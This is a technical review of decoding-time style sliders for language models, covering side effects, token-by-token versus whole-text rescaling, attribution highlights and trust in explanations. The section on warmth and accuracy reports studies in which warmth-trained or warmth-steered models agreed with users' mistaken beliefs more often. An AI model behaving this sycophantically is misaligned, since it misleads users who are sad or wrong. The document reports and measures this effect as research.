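For both methods, the slope fell by about 42% from one attribute to three. Double counting can't fully explain this drop, because numeric instructions don't add influence scores. A short text may have limited room for three styles at once. The tests with one, two and three attributes also used different sets of attributes, which may account for part of the drop.

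These slopes don't measure side effects, because the judge rated only the active attributes. If a text became ruder as the "tense" setting rose, the judge would have rated only how tense it was.

### Measuring change in the wrong direction

Chang and colleagues measure side effects by treating each text as a point in a space with one axis per attribute, scaled from 0 to 1. They call this a goal-space. The source text is at z0, the user's goal is at z*, and the model's rewrite is at ẑ. With |x| for the length of x, the measures are:

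- Steering error = |z* − ẑ|, the distance between the goal and the rewrite.
- Miscalibration = |the part of z* − ẑ along the requested direction| / |z* − z0|.
- Orthogonality = |the part of z* − ẑ at right angles to the requested direction| / |ẑ − z0|.

Orthogonality measures side effects. In the earlier email example, the user wants formality to rise from 0.3 to 0.6 and length to stay at 0.5. Suppose the new draft scores 0.5 for formality and 0.7 for length. It misses the goal by 0.1 on formality and 0.2 on length, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22. Formality rose 0.1 less than the requested 0.3, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.3 = 0.33. The draft moved 0.2 on each axis, a total distance of 0.28. Orthogonality is the unrequested change in length divided by that distance, or 0.2/0.28 = 0.71, which corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees between the requested change and the actual one.

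The main test paired 64 source texts with 32 goals each, for a total of 2,048 rewriting requests. The axes were reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, all scored by fixed formulas. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking levels at random. Its median orthogonality was 0.718, the lowest of any model tested and almost the same as in the email example.

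This figure probably overstates how much the models changed attributes that the requests didn't mention. Each request involved three of the four attributes, leaving only one unmentioned, and orthogonality also rises when a model changes the requested attributes in the wrong proportions. If a user asks for equal increases in formality and difficulty and the model raises only formality, orthogonality is 0.71 even though no other attribute changed.

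When a request mentioned reading difficulty but not formality, Llama 3.3 70B generally made texts more formal as it made them harder to read. Its steering error was also lower when a request moved the two attributes in the same direction (0.404) than in opposite directions (0.535).

The formulas do not force this link, because reading difficulty depends on word and sentence length, while formality depends on parts of speech, such as the share of nouns compared with pronouns and verbs. In one example, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B had to make a text more formal but easier to read. It replaced "i know x from high school" with a sentence beginning "The individual in question, who shall be referred to as X". The longer words throughout the rewrite raised its reading difficulty by about seven school grades.

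### Attempts to reduce side effects

Chang and colleagues tried several kinds of prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, including one that told the model to change nothing else, even if the result sounded awkward. More detailed instructions without that restriction reduced median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but orthogonality, which measures unrequested changes, stayed high with every prompt.

Choosing the best of four drafts worked better, giving the small model a median orthogonality of 0.673, lower than any model achieved with one draft. But this method requires scoring each draft against the goal, which is easy for word counts and much harder for warmth.

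They also trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for low steering error. This test used only reading difficulty and formality, and each request was for a change in one of them, so orthogonality measured only unrequested change. The table gives averages over 1,024 requests, so its figures are not comparable with the medians from the main test.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
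|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 drafts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained only to reduce orthogonality | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

The original model's miscalibration was close to 1, the value for an unchanged text, so it made almost none of the requested change. After training on steering error, it made far more of that change, with about the same proportion of side effects. Training only against side effects almost removed them, but the requested attribute ended up further from its target, on average, than if the model had left every text unchanged.

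The model trained on steering error learned some useful techniques. In the example that called for more formal but easier text, it used longer words and offset them by cutting the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5. In another case, it made a news story more informal with phrases like "totally getting roasted". The added filler lengthened the sentences from 23 words to 33, and the reading level rose by almost three grades.

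Chang and colleagues also compare orthogonality between requests to move both attributes in the same direction and requests to move them in opposite directions. They report that training shrank the gap from 0.114 to 0.005. Most of that change came from same-direction requests, for which orthogonality rose from 0.216 to 0.322. For opposite-direction requests, it fell only from 0.330 to 0.317. The smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that the model learned to control the two attributes separately.

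### Newer models and other kinds of steering

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They asked for one of 13 styles at a time, such as friendly, professional or expert, and paired each answer with a neutral one of similar length. A judge model then decided which of the two showed more of each style.

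If asking for one style had no effect on another, each answer would win about half the time. Across the 156 pairs of a requested and an unrequested style, the win rate differed from 50% by an average of 16.6 percentage points, and 59% of pairs differed by at least 10 points. Many of these shifts are harmless, since few people who ask for a helpful answer would object to a more informative one. But in everyday conversation, asking six of the eight models to be friendly made them seem less professional. Llama 3.1 8B's friendly answers won on professionalism in 37.6% of 500 comparisons.

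Cho and colleagues tried to correct such side effects with extra instructions, steering and two kinds of training. These fixes often moved the affected style in the right direction but commonly weakened the requested one. The researchers suggest that this is because the same words and content express both styles. Removing a joke from an email, for example, might make it more professional but less friendly. A slider that makes particular words more or less likely would have the same problem.

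Stronger steering also tends to bring more side effects. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. They measured how clearly each method made the model express a concept and how it affected the model's fluency, knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness. Methods that expressed the concept more strongly generally caused more side effects. Any activation-steering method that beat prompting at expressing the concept also caused more side effects overall than prompting did.

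*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) gives an example of side effects increasing suddenly in language models that generate text by diffusion. Adjusting features inside the network made the text more positive. Adjusting 20 features controlled sentiment well and had modest effects on other attributes. With 50, a classifier's confidence that one model's text was formal rose to 94.5%, from 57.7% without steering.

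Decoding-time sliders still lack a comparable test. Chang and colleagues tested prompting, selection among drafts and training, and none of the 23 methods that Yang and colleagues compared adjusts token scores. Allowing for differences between models, the prompting results do apply to a single slider at λ = 1, where it is identical to prompting. Above 1, side effects probably grow along with the requested style. Researchers could check this fairly easily with goal-space measurements, since fixed formulas can score length and reading difficulty at every slider position.

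### When a warmer tone makes answers less accurate

Changing a model's style can also affect its accuracy, which is more serious than a change in sentence length because it can mislead the reader. The strongest evidence of this comes from training rather than decoding-time steering. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers in a warmer style while preserving their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten answers and tested them on factual and medical questions, among others.

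On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. Training three of the models on cold, direct answers did not produce a similar drop in accuracy, so the training process itself was probably not the cause. The warm answers were also shorter, but the gap was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length.

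Ibrahim and colleagues gave the same three models a system prompt asking for warmth. This reduced accuracy less than training did, and less consistently across models and tasks. But when users stated a mistaken belief, accuracy still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen 32B and up to 12 for Llama 70B.

Activation steering also shows a link between warmth and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 2 7B Chat away from sycophancy. Its sycophancy score fell from 85% to 46%, but its warmth score also fell, from 61.5% to 26.5%. Adding a warmth direction in the usual way raised warmth only to 30%. Transforming the two directions so that each had its own axis separated the traits only partly, with warmth reaching 42–43% and sycophancy at 51.5%.

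There is less evidence on how decoding-time steering affects accuracy, and none of it concerns warmth. Context Steering caused a small loss of accuracy on a science test, but this is only mildly reassuring because the models trained to be warm also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model that lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models' errors increased most when a user was sad or mistaken, which a multiple-choice science test doesn't cover. If "be warm" makes a model more likely to open with "You're right", raising λ would make that opening more likely still, whether or not the user is right.

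## What adjusting one token at a time cannot do

Some properties of a text depend mostly on word choice. Words like "please" and "thanks" make an email more polite, and a control can add them one at a time. But length, structure, irony and the order of an argument are properties of the whole text. No single word makes an essay 400 words long or puts an objection before the conclusion, and an ironic remark can use the same words as a sincere one.

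Many attributes depend on both. SWAI's accuracy on reading level was 84.5% with Llama 3.1 8B and 71.1% with the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B. On politeness, the smaller model did slightly better, with 79.2% against 77.2%. An and colleagues suggest that reading level requires consistency over a long passage, which takes a more capable model, whereas politeness does not. Results from only two models are weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible.

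Malleable Prompting puts paragraph counts into the prompt but controls "concise" with a slider. The decoding formula has no term for a target length, so raising λ makes brief wording more likely at each step but doesn't set the total length.

### When the first word decides the rest

Suppose a model's first token is A or B with equal probability. The finished text is formal 90% of the time after A and 10% after B. Out of 100 texts, 45 formal ones begin with A and five begin with B. If we keep only the formal texts, 45 out of 50, or 90%, begin with A.

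Now suppose a control only blocks informal words as they come up. If neither A nor B is itself informal, the control does nothing at the first step and A stays at 50%. Every text may come out formal, but half of them begin with B, five times the share among formal texts the model writes without the control. After B, the model would normally continue formally only one time in ten, so the continuations the control forces are likely to sound stilted.

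The methods described so far escape this to different degrees:

- A word table helps if A is more common in formal texts than elsewhere. SWAI's default bonus would raise A to 82% if it favoured A and not B. But A would get the same bonus in the middle of a sentence, where it may have no bearing on formality.
- A classifier that predicts whether the finished text will be formal, as in FUDGE, gives exactly 90% if its predictions are right.
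- A phrase in the prompt also gives 90%, if the model responds to "be formal" by writing formal texts in their natural proportions.

The phrase works because a model's probability for a token accounts for every text that could follow it, so drawing tokens one at a time from the model's own probabilities is the same as drawing a complete text from them. At λ = 1, a single slider therefore gives the model's own answer to the request, with whatever planning the model is capable of, but problems arise at other values.

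### Many small rescalings instead of one

An ideal slider might apply the formula to complete texts. It would give each text x a weight of p0(x)^(1−λ) · pa(x)^λ, then divide by one constant so that the probabilities of all possible texts sum to one. Software cannot do this directly, because there are far too many possible texts. It applies the formula to each token and rescales every time, which gives

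q(x) = p0(x)^(1−λ) · pa(x)^λ / (Z1 · Z2 · … · ZT),

where Zt is the sum that the software divides by at step t. The product of these sums is the correction mentioned earlier, which differs from text to text. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives this derivation for temperature, and the algebra carries over to λ. At λ = 0 and λ = 1, every Zt equals 1 and the two versions agree. At other values they generally don't.

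The table shows the probability of A in the example, assuming that "be formal" makes the model write only formal texts.

| λ | Formula applied to whole texts | Formula applied token by token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 75% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 98.8% |
| 3 | 90% | 99.9% |

At λ = 2, the difference comes from the second step. After A, a formal continuation has a probability of 0.9 without the phrase and 1 with it, so Z2 = 1²/0.9 = 1.11. After B, the probabilities are 0.1 and 1, so Z2 = 10. A formal continuation after B is therefore strong evidence that the writer was following the phrase. In the whole-text version, this evidence makes up for B's weak start. Token-by-token rescaling removes it by dividing by Z2, because each step compares only the tokens available at that point.

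In the whole-text column, moving the slider between 0.5 and 3 has no effect. Each text in the example is either formal or not, so there is no uncertainty for the slider to change. Real texts are formal to varying degrees, so a real whole-text slider would have some effect. Still, a user would not necessarily prefer the exact version.

People often mistakenly believe that the two versions are equivalent. *Progress by Pieces* (2025), a paper on image generation, notes that early accounts described guidance as sampling from a reweighted distribution over whole outputs, and that later analyses found this generally incorrect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, correct the same misconception about temperature. Low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of everything that could follow a token, then raises the total to a power. Whole-text sharpening raises the probability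 of each complete text to that power before adding, so it favours tokens that lead to a few very likely texts over tokens that lead to many unlikely ones.

*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives a two-token example in which some answers begin with a token whose continuations are uncertain. Sharpening the whole text with a power of 2 gives these answers a total probability of 0.213, while adjusting each token with the corresponding temperature gives them 0.308. According to *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026), closing such a gap requires information at each step about what can follow every candidate token. The two forward passes behind the influence score provide probabilities for the next token only.

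Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show the effect on real text in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. They gave GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the two sets of probabilities to find people who are both. Multiplying token by token gave relatively too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". Generic words such as "a" and "my" are likely openings under both prompts, so this method favors them at the start, before a name that would suit both prompts can appear.

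The researchers then scored 200 completions with a prompt that asked directly for a favourite "physicist and author". These scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-text products and 0.090 with the token-by-token products. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because the 200 completions came from a search guided by the token-by-token scores, which probably narrowed the range of those scores. The test also used only one pair of prompts on an old model, and it blended two prompts rather than amplifying one. Still, it suggests that when a user combines two sliders, the text may drift towards bland wording that suits both.

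### Scoring a text before it is finished

Reward models and classifiers have a related problem. Most reward models learn from complete answers, but a decoding method has to score unfinished ones. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model trained only on complete texts may give any score to an unfinished one. In the extreme case, it scores every unfinished text 0 and gives the real score only at the last token. Training cannot rule this out, because the model still scores every complete text correctly. The software would then have no steering effect until the final token, so A would stay at 50% in the A/B example.

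Their repair, PARGS, also trains the reward model on openings. If people preferred one answer to another, PARGS treats the first ten tokens of the preferred answer as better than the first ten of the other, and does the same at every other length. Any single comparison may be wrong, since a bad answer can start well. But with enough data, the score reflects how likely an opening is to lead to a preferred answer, which is what the A/B example requires.

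The table gives the average reward that a separate reward model assigned to 100 answers on each of three tasks. ARGS is an earlier method that uses a reward model trained only on complete texts.

| Method | Summaries of forum posts | Dialogue | General requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best of ten complete drafts | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

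Training on openings clearly helped with summaries, where GPT-4 also preferred PARGS's output to ARGS's in 73% of comparisons. In dialogue, the gain over ARGS was smaller than the margin of error. On two of the three tasks, choosing among complete drafts did far better than both methods.

PARGS still doesn't reproduce the distribution over whole texts that the reward implies. Rashid and colleagues show that its token probabilities correspond to a ratio between two different distributions, each for openings of a different length. An exact rule would have to sum over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length.

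Other repairs estimate this sum. According to *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025), earlier methods either train a network to look ahead or sample continuations. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) uses a hidden Markov model, a simpler statistical model of text that makes such sums manageable. A developer could prepare any of these for a fixed formality slider. For a phrase a user has just typed, only sampling would be practical, and sampling several continuations for every candidate token takes a lot of computation.

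### Fluency and variety at high settings

Token-by-token control can also damage the text. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) measured this across a range of guidance strengths in masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks across a text instead of writing from left to right, so its thresholds may not carry over to ordinary language models. The unguided model already used all three requested keywords 69% of the time, so a strength of 0 on the paper's scale appears to be ordinary prompting, or λ = 1.

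A little guidance made texts more fluent. At a strength of 0.5, perplexity fell from 84 to 31 for sentiment and from 255 to 121 for length, and it was lowest at this strength for all seven subtasks. Above about 1, perplexity rose again. At 4, it was between 3.6 and 11.2 times its minimum, and length control suffered most. Stronger guidance brought little extra control. The next table shows how often the output contained all the requested keywords.

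| Keywords requested | Strength 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69% | 86% | 77% | 84% | 74% | 77% |
| 4 | 53% | 78% | 70% | 74% | 67% | 72% |
| 5 | 32% | 65% | 66% | 62% | 60% | 60% |

Almost all of the gain came with the first half step. A keyword either appears or doesn't, so a tone might keep getting stronger at higher settings, but the fluency figures are a good reason to keep a slider's maximum modest.

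*Flow Map Language Models* (2026) tested much higher strengths, also on models that do not write from left to right. Its comparison methods used the same formula as Malleable Prompting, but with a weakened copy of the model in place of the run without the phrase. They failed by the paper's criteria at strengths of 10 and above, producing text that was either nonsense (a perplexity above 1,000) or had very little variety (an entropy below 3.9). According to the paper, this happens because strong guidance magnifies errors in how the model relates tokens to each other. Malleable Prompting's slope test also went up to 10.

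Reduced variety can be a problem well before the text breaks down. Guidance lowers entropy unless the scores with and without the condition have little in common, according to *Exploring More to Solve More* (2026). Sanchez and colleagues also measured lower entropy with guidance. A user who sets "enthusiastic" to 3 and asks for another draft may therefore get nearly the same one.

However, steering doesn't always reduce variety. Rashid and colleagues generated ten answers to each of 50 requests and measured how much the answers overlapped. The overlap averaged 0.203 for PARGS and 0.230 for ordinary sampling, so the PARGS answers were more varied.

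Repetition is harder to judge because perplexity can miss it. A text that repeats one sentence is highly predictable, so it may score well. The SWAI tests also used a penalty on repeated runs of tokens, which would have hidden some of the repetition that steering caused.

### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write a passage of reasoning before the answer. Someone who asks for a playful email presumably doesn't need playful reasoning, and steering the reasoning could introduce errors. Karan and Du point to research on "pivotal tokens", a few choices that largely determine whether a solution is correct. If a tone setting leads the model to make one of these choices wrongly, the mistake carries over into the answer. The loss of accuracy on arithmetic problems under strong guidance suggests a similar risk.

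But a model can also plan a whole text in its reasoning. It might decide to open with a mock complaint and reveal the joke at the end, which no adjustment to individual words would produce. Keeping the preference out of the reasoning would prevent the model from planning the text around it.

A sensible default would be to include the phrase in the prompt while the model reasons, without amplifying it, and to start scaling at the first token of the answer. But the text so far would then include the reasoning in both of the runs used to compute the influence score. If the reasoning contains "the user wants a formal email", the run without the phrase will also favour "Dear", so the influence score shrinks and the slider loses much of its effect.

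The software could delete the reasoning from the text the model reads in the run without the phrase. The score would then also reflect all the other choices made in the reasoning, such as which facts to mention, and raising λ would amplify those choices along with the tone.

There is little evidence on which option works best. Qwen3-8B can reason before answering, but Zhang and colleagues do not report whether it did in their tests, and Chan and colleagues left reasoning models out of theirs.

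### Working with whole drafts

Choosing among finished drafts avoids the problem in the A/B example. If the software generates complete texts and keeps only the formal ones, 90% of those will begin with A, without any rescaling or prediction. This method can also handle properties of the whole text, such as word count or the order of an argument, as long as there is a way to score them.

*Value-Aware Post-Decoding Reranking for Training-Free Personalisation of LLM Outputs* (Slanina, 2026), another Delft bachelor's thesis, ranked drafts by how well they matched each user's tolerance for different kinds of toxicity. This brought the chosen drafts 23–28% closer to the answers that users had preferred. Ranking with a language model and ranking with a set of automatic toxicity scores gave nearly the same result. Coroi's steering, also based on PRISM ratings, achieved 15–21%, though differences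 in set-up may account for some of that gap.

Slanina points out that the same drafts can be ranked again for a different user. They could also be ranked again for a different slider setting, so after waiting for the first batch, a user who moved the slider would see another draft almost immediately.

The main limitation of best-of-n generation is that at least one draft must have the desired property. If one draft in a hundred has it, a set of ten drafts has about a 10% chance of including one, and a set of 128 has about a 72% chance. Best-of-ten generation also adds nine times the computation of a single draft. Rashid and colleagues estimate that PARGS adds only 0.47 times the computation of a single draft when a small reward model guides Llama 2 7B, but 4.3 times when the main model is as small as GPT-2 Large.

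Sequential Monte Carlo is a compromise between steering tokens and choosing among drafts. The software writes several drafts in parallel and gives each a weight that corrects for the rescaling at every token. When a few drafts hold most of the weight, it replaces low-weight drafts with copies of the high-weight ones. With enough drafts, the results approach the whole-text distribution. Chan and colleagues used ten drafts to combine pairs of prompts. This generally produced more correct answers than the better prompt alone on database queries, arithmetic problems, word sorting and structured data, but not on multiple-choice questions. Their tests did not include open-ended writing, where a tone slider would be used.

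The A/B example shows why ten drafts may be too few for a slider. At λ = 2, token-by-token steering starts a draft with B only 1.2% of the time. The correction would weight a formal text that begins with B nine times as heavily as one that begins with A, which restores the whole-text share of 10%. But in 88% of runs, none of the ten drafts begins with B, so the correction has no B draft to reweight.

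Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found a similar problem in practice with *Power-SMC* (2026), which uses sequential Monte Carlo to sharpen a model's distribution over whole answers. With 64 drafts and a power of 4, the effective number of drafts fell to about eight within 64 tokens, as most of the weight shifted to a few of them. By the end, the 64 drafts had only six different openings among them. A simpler method, which periodically kept the most probable partial drafts and copied them, achieved most of the gains.

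Karan and Du's sampler repeatedly picks a random point in a draft, rewrites everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version. They report reasoning gains close to those from reinforcement learning. Talwar and colleagues found that at high powers, nearly every change the sampler accepted made the text more probable, so it behaved like a search for likely answers instead of drawing from the intended distribution.

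Talwar and colleagues also trained a model to match the whole-text distribution directly, and it came much closer than the samplers. This training improved accuracy on mathematics and science questions only for some models and tasks. Although these tests measured correctness rather than tone, they weaken the case for an exact whole-text slider. For style, it is simpler to generate a few drafts at a moderate λ and let the user or a scoring model choose one, and that choice can also take length and structure into account.

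## Whether highlighted words show what a control did

Malleable Prompting's attribution highlights are meant to help users work out what a slider did to the text. When the user clicks a control, the interface underlines the sentences that the control affected and shows the wording it favoured in green and the wording it discouraged in red. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, clicking "funny" in a comparison of two phones turns "Oh boy" and "a spoon made of glitter" green.

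### The attribution ratio

For sliders and toggles, the software computes a ratio for every token x in the draft:

φ(x) = (probability of x under the full settings) / (probability of x with this one control set to zero)

Both probabilities are for the same position, after the same preceding words. A token is green if the ratio is above 1.1, red if it is below 0.9, and unmarked otherwise.

In the earlier email example, with formality at 2, "Dear" had a probability of 0.89, compared with 0.30 without the phrase. Its ratio is 3.0, so it would be green. The probability of "Hello" fell from 0.60 to 0.09. If the software drew it, its ratio of 0.16 would make it red.

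A red word therefore got into the draft despite the control. Highlights cannot mark the words a control kept out, because those words aren't in the draft. When the "playful" explanation of language models lost its warning about incorrect information, no highlight could have shown that the sentence was missing.

Menus and steppers change the wording of the prompt, so they have no λ to set to zero. Instead, the system gives GPT-5.3 the prompt and the finished text and instructs it to copy out the passages that a phrase such as "my boss" determined. These highlights come from another model's interpretation of the text, not from a comparison of probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues report no test of their accuracy. A user who clicks a slider and then a menu sees highlights both times and may not realise that they come from different methods.

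### One control at a time

Zhang and colleagues call their ratio a Shapley attribution, after a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) explain that a player's share is a weighted average of how much the result changes when that player joins each possible combination of the other players. The ratio in Malleable Prompting uses only the combination in which all the other controls are active. This simpler method is called leave-one-out, and Naudot and colleagues prove that its shares need not add up to the total.

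The difference matters when sliders overlap. In the earlier example with "friendly" and "warm" both at 3, the probability of an exclamation mark rose from 2% to 99%, a factor of about 49. Removing either slider lowers the probability only to 57%, so each gets a ratio of just 1.7. The Shapley method, applied to log-probabilities, would credit each slider with a factor of 7, which together account for the full increase (7 × 7 = 49).

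Suppose the user adds a third near-synonym, also set to 3. Removing any one of the three leaves the exclamation mark's probability at 99%, so all three ratios are about 1.01. Clicking any one slider therefore doesn't highlight the exclamation mark, even though the three together made it almost certain. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in teams of AI agents, where removing one agent makes no difference if a duplicate covers its work.

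Zhang and colleagues say that leave-one-out keeps the computation feasible, but the software already holds every influence score in memory, so it could work out any combination of settings without running the model again. Three sliders have eight on/off combinations and five have 32, so computing them all seems feasible for the number of sliders most people would use.

### Why a green word can become less likely

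Raising the slider doesn't always make a green word even more likely, though users would naturally read the color that way. Suppose an email can open in three ways, and "be formal" doubles the probability of "Dear" but multiplies that of "Esteemed" by eight.

| Next token | F | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi | −0.72 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Dear | +0.69 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
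| Esteemed | +2.08 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Average F | | −0.28 | 0.32 | 1.03 | 1.62 |

At λ = 2, "Dear" has a ratio of 2.0 and is green. Raising the slider to 3 almost halves its probability because "Esteemed" displaces it, so the ratio for "Dear" falls to 1.06 and the mark disappears. At 3.33, just beyond the slider's maximum, the ratio is 0.76 and "Dear" would be red, although the phrase itself favours the word.

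The last row of the table explains this. Write p_μ for the probabilities when the control has strength μ and all the other controls stay where they are. From the decoding formula,

log p_μ(x) = log p_0(x) + μF(x) − log Z(μ),

where Z(μ) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. The slope of this expression as μ increases is F(x) − E_μ[F], where E_μ[F] is the average influence over the whole vocabulary, weighted by the probabilities at strength μ. Adding up the slopes from 0 to λ gives the logarithm of the ratio:

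log φ(x) = ∫ from 0 to λ of (F(x) − E_μ[F]) dμ

A token gains probability only while its influence, F, is above the average. The average rises with μ because a stronger setting moves probability towards tokens with a high F (its slope is the variance of F, which is never negative). So once a token's probability starts to fall, it keeps falling as the strength increases. The probability of "Dear" peaks at about μ = 1.5, where the average reaches its F of 0.69.

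### The faithfulness test

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the marks predict how token probabilities change when a slider moves. They reused the 30 settings from the slope test, with ten prompts for each. Qwen3-8B wrote a text with the sliders at level 5 of 7, and the software marked its tokens. The researchers then changed one slider to level 7, 3 or 1 and recalculated the probability of every token in the same text. A green token should become more likely when its slider is raised and less likely when the slider is lowered, and a red token should do the opposite.

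| Tokens | Moved as predicted |
|---|---|
| All highlighted tokens | 81.4% |
| Green | 85.1% |
| Red | 58.1% |
| Neutral (unmarked) | 67.2% |
| Highlighted, but a different slider moved | 60.8% |

Agreement was 83.2% with one active attribute and 80.8% with three, so combining sliders made little difference.

Some of this agreement follows from the algebra and would occur with any model. If the test used the same scale as the slope test, level 5 was λ = 3.33 and the other levels were 10, −3.33 and −10. A green token is more likely at 3.33 than at 0, so its probability must be rising at 0 and at every lower strength. Lowering the slider to −3.33 or −10 therefore makes the token less likely. A red token is less likely at 3.33 than at 0, so its probability has already passed its peak by 3.33, and raising the slider to 10 must lower it further.

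| Slider moves from 3.33 to | Green token | Red token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Should rise, not guaranteed | Should fall, guaranteed |
| −3.33 | Should fall, guaranteed | Should rise, not guaranteed |
| −10 | Should fall, guaranteed | Should rise, not guaranteed |

If the three moves count equally, the algebra alone produces 67% agreement for green tokens and 33% for red ones. The reported 85.1% for green tokens therefore requires that they rose about 55% of the time when the slider went up, only slightly better than chance. The 58.1% for red tokens requires that they rose only about 37% of the time when it went down. The averages imply that about 86% of the highlighted tokens were green, so the algebra guaranteed roughly 62 of the 81 percentage points of agreement.

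The neutral tokens are also a less useful comparison than they seem. Zhang and colleagues expected them to score near chance, but they scored 67.2%. This is probably because the text came from the level-5 settings, so it consists mostly of words that were probable there, and these tend to become less likely when a slider moves far in either direction. If every token became less likely on every move, green marks would be right on two moves out of three and red marks on one. With 86% green marks, that comes to 62%, close to the 60.8% for moving a different slider. The higher score of 81.0% for moving a token's own slider shows that the marks are specific to each control, but not that they predict much beyond what the formula guarantees.

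The results also don't transfer directly to the slider that people use, which runs from 0 to 3. On that slider, a red mark always gives the right direction for the same text. A red token is less likely at the current setting than at 0, so it is past its peak, and raising the setting makes it less likely still while lowering it makes it more likely. The test must have gone outside this range, because red tokens would otherwise have scored 100% instead of the reported 58.1%. For green tokens, the direction is guaranteed only when the slider moves all the way down to 0, where they are less likely by definition. The reported advantage of green over red therefore comes from the range tested, and between 0 and 3 red marks are at least as reliable as green ones.

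A more basic limit is that the test used a fixed text. A user who moves a slider gets a new draft, and the test can't show whether "Oh boy" will remain in it or whether similar phrases will become more common. Finding out would require generating new drafts at neighbouring settings and counting how often the marked kind of wording appears.

### Three things called transparency

One reason a user may call an interface transparent is that its settings are visible. A row of sliders shows that formality is at 2 and humour at 0.5, which is easier to check than six messages of typed requests. The displayed settings are accurate whatever effect the controls have.

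Another claim is that the interface shows which words a setting favoured. The attribution ratio does show this, one word at a time, given the text before each word. Within that limit the calculation is exact, apart from the problem with overlapping sliders.

Highlights only partly explain why the text came out as it did. Suppose the formality slider leads the model to open with "Dear Ms Alvarez". The slider then has less direct influence on later words, so their ratios stay near 1 and the rest of the email is mostly unmarked. The slider made the whole email formal, but the highlights show its effect mainly in the first line. The content may also depend on things no control represents, such as the model's training or the provider's instructions. Zhang and colleagues describe the marks as a local signal, not a causal explanation of the model's reasoning.

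Participants in the Malleable Prompting study rated it much more transparent than ordinary chat, but the rating could reflect any of these meanings. The survey took five of its questions from *AI Chains* (2021), a study of an interface that splits a task into visible steps. The transparency item covers both whether the system is "transparent about how it arrives at its final result" and whether the user "could roughly track its progress". A participant could agree with it simply because the settings and earlier drafts were easy to see.

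### Explanations without information

People may also feel better informed when they have learned nothing. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. For a small job of five pages, 60% agreed when the researcher gave no reason, 94% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the reason was "because I have to make copies". Psychologists call a reason like the last one, which adds no information, a placebic explanation.

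Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea with a simulated diet app. Thirty people in three groups of ten chose meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. One group saw no explanations, one saw real ones about calories and nutrition, and one saw placebic ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The app recommended a salad for lunch.

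| Out of ten people | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The groups were very small, and everyone had a background in IT. The placebic version also included the claim that the recommended meal would give the best result, which may explain some of the salad choices. Still, eight people felt they understood an algorithm that the app gave them no information about, so a feeling of understanding is poor evidence that an explanation was informative.

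The effect isn't universal. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people guess, with an AI's help, whether Eurovision songs had won or lost. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations. Real explanations can also help people judge answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who couldn't solve a problem themselves performed much better when they saw the model's reasoning, or a summary of it, than when they saw only its answer.

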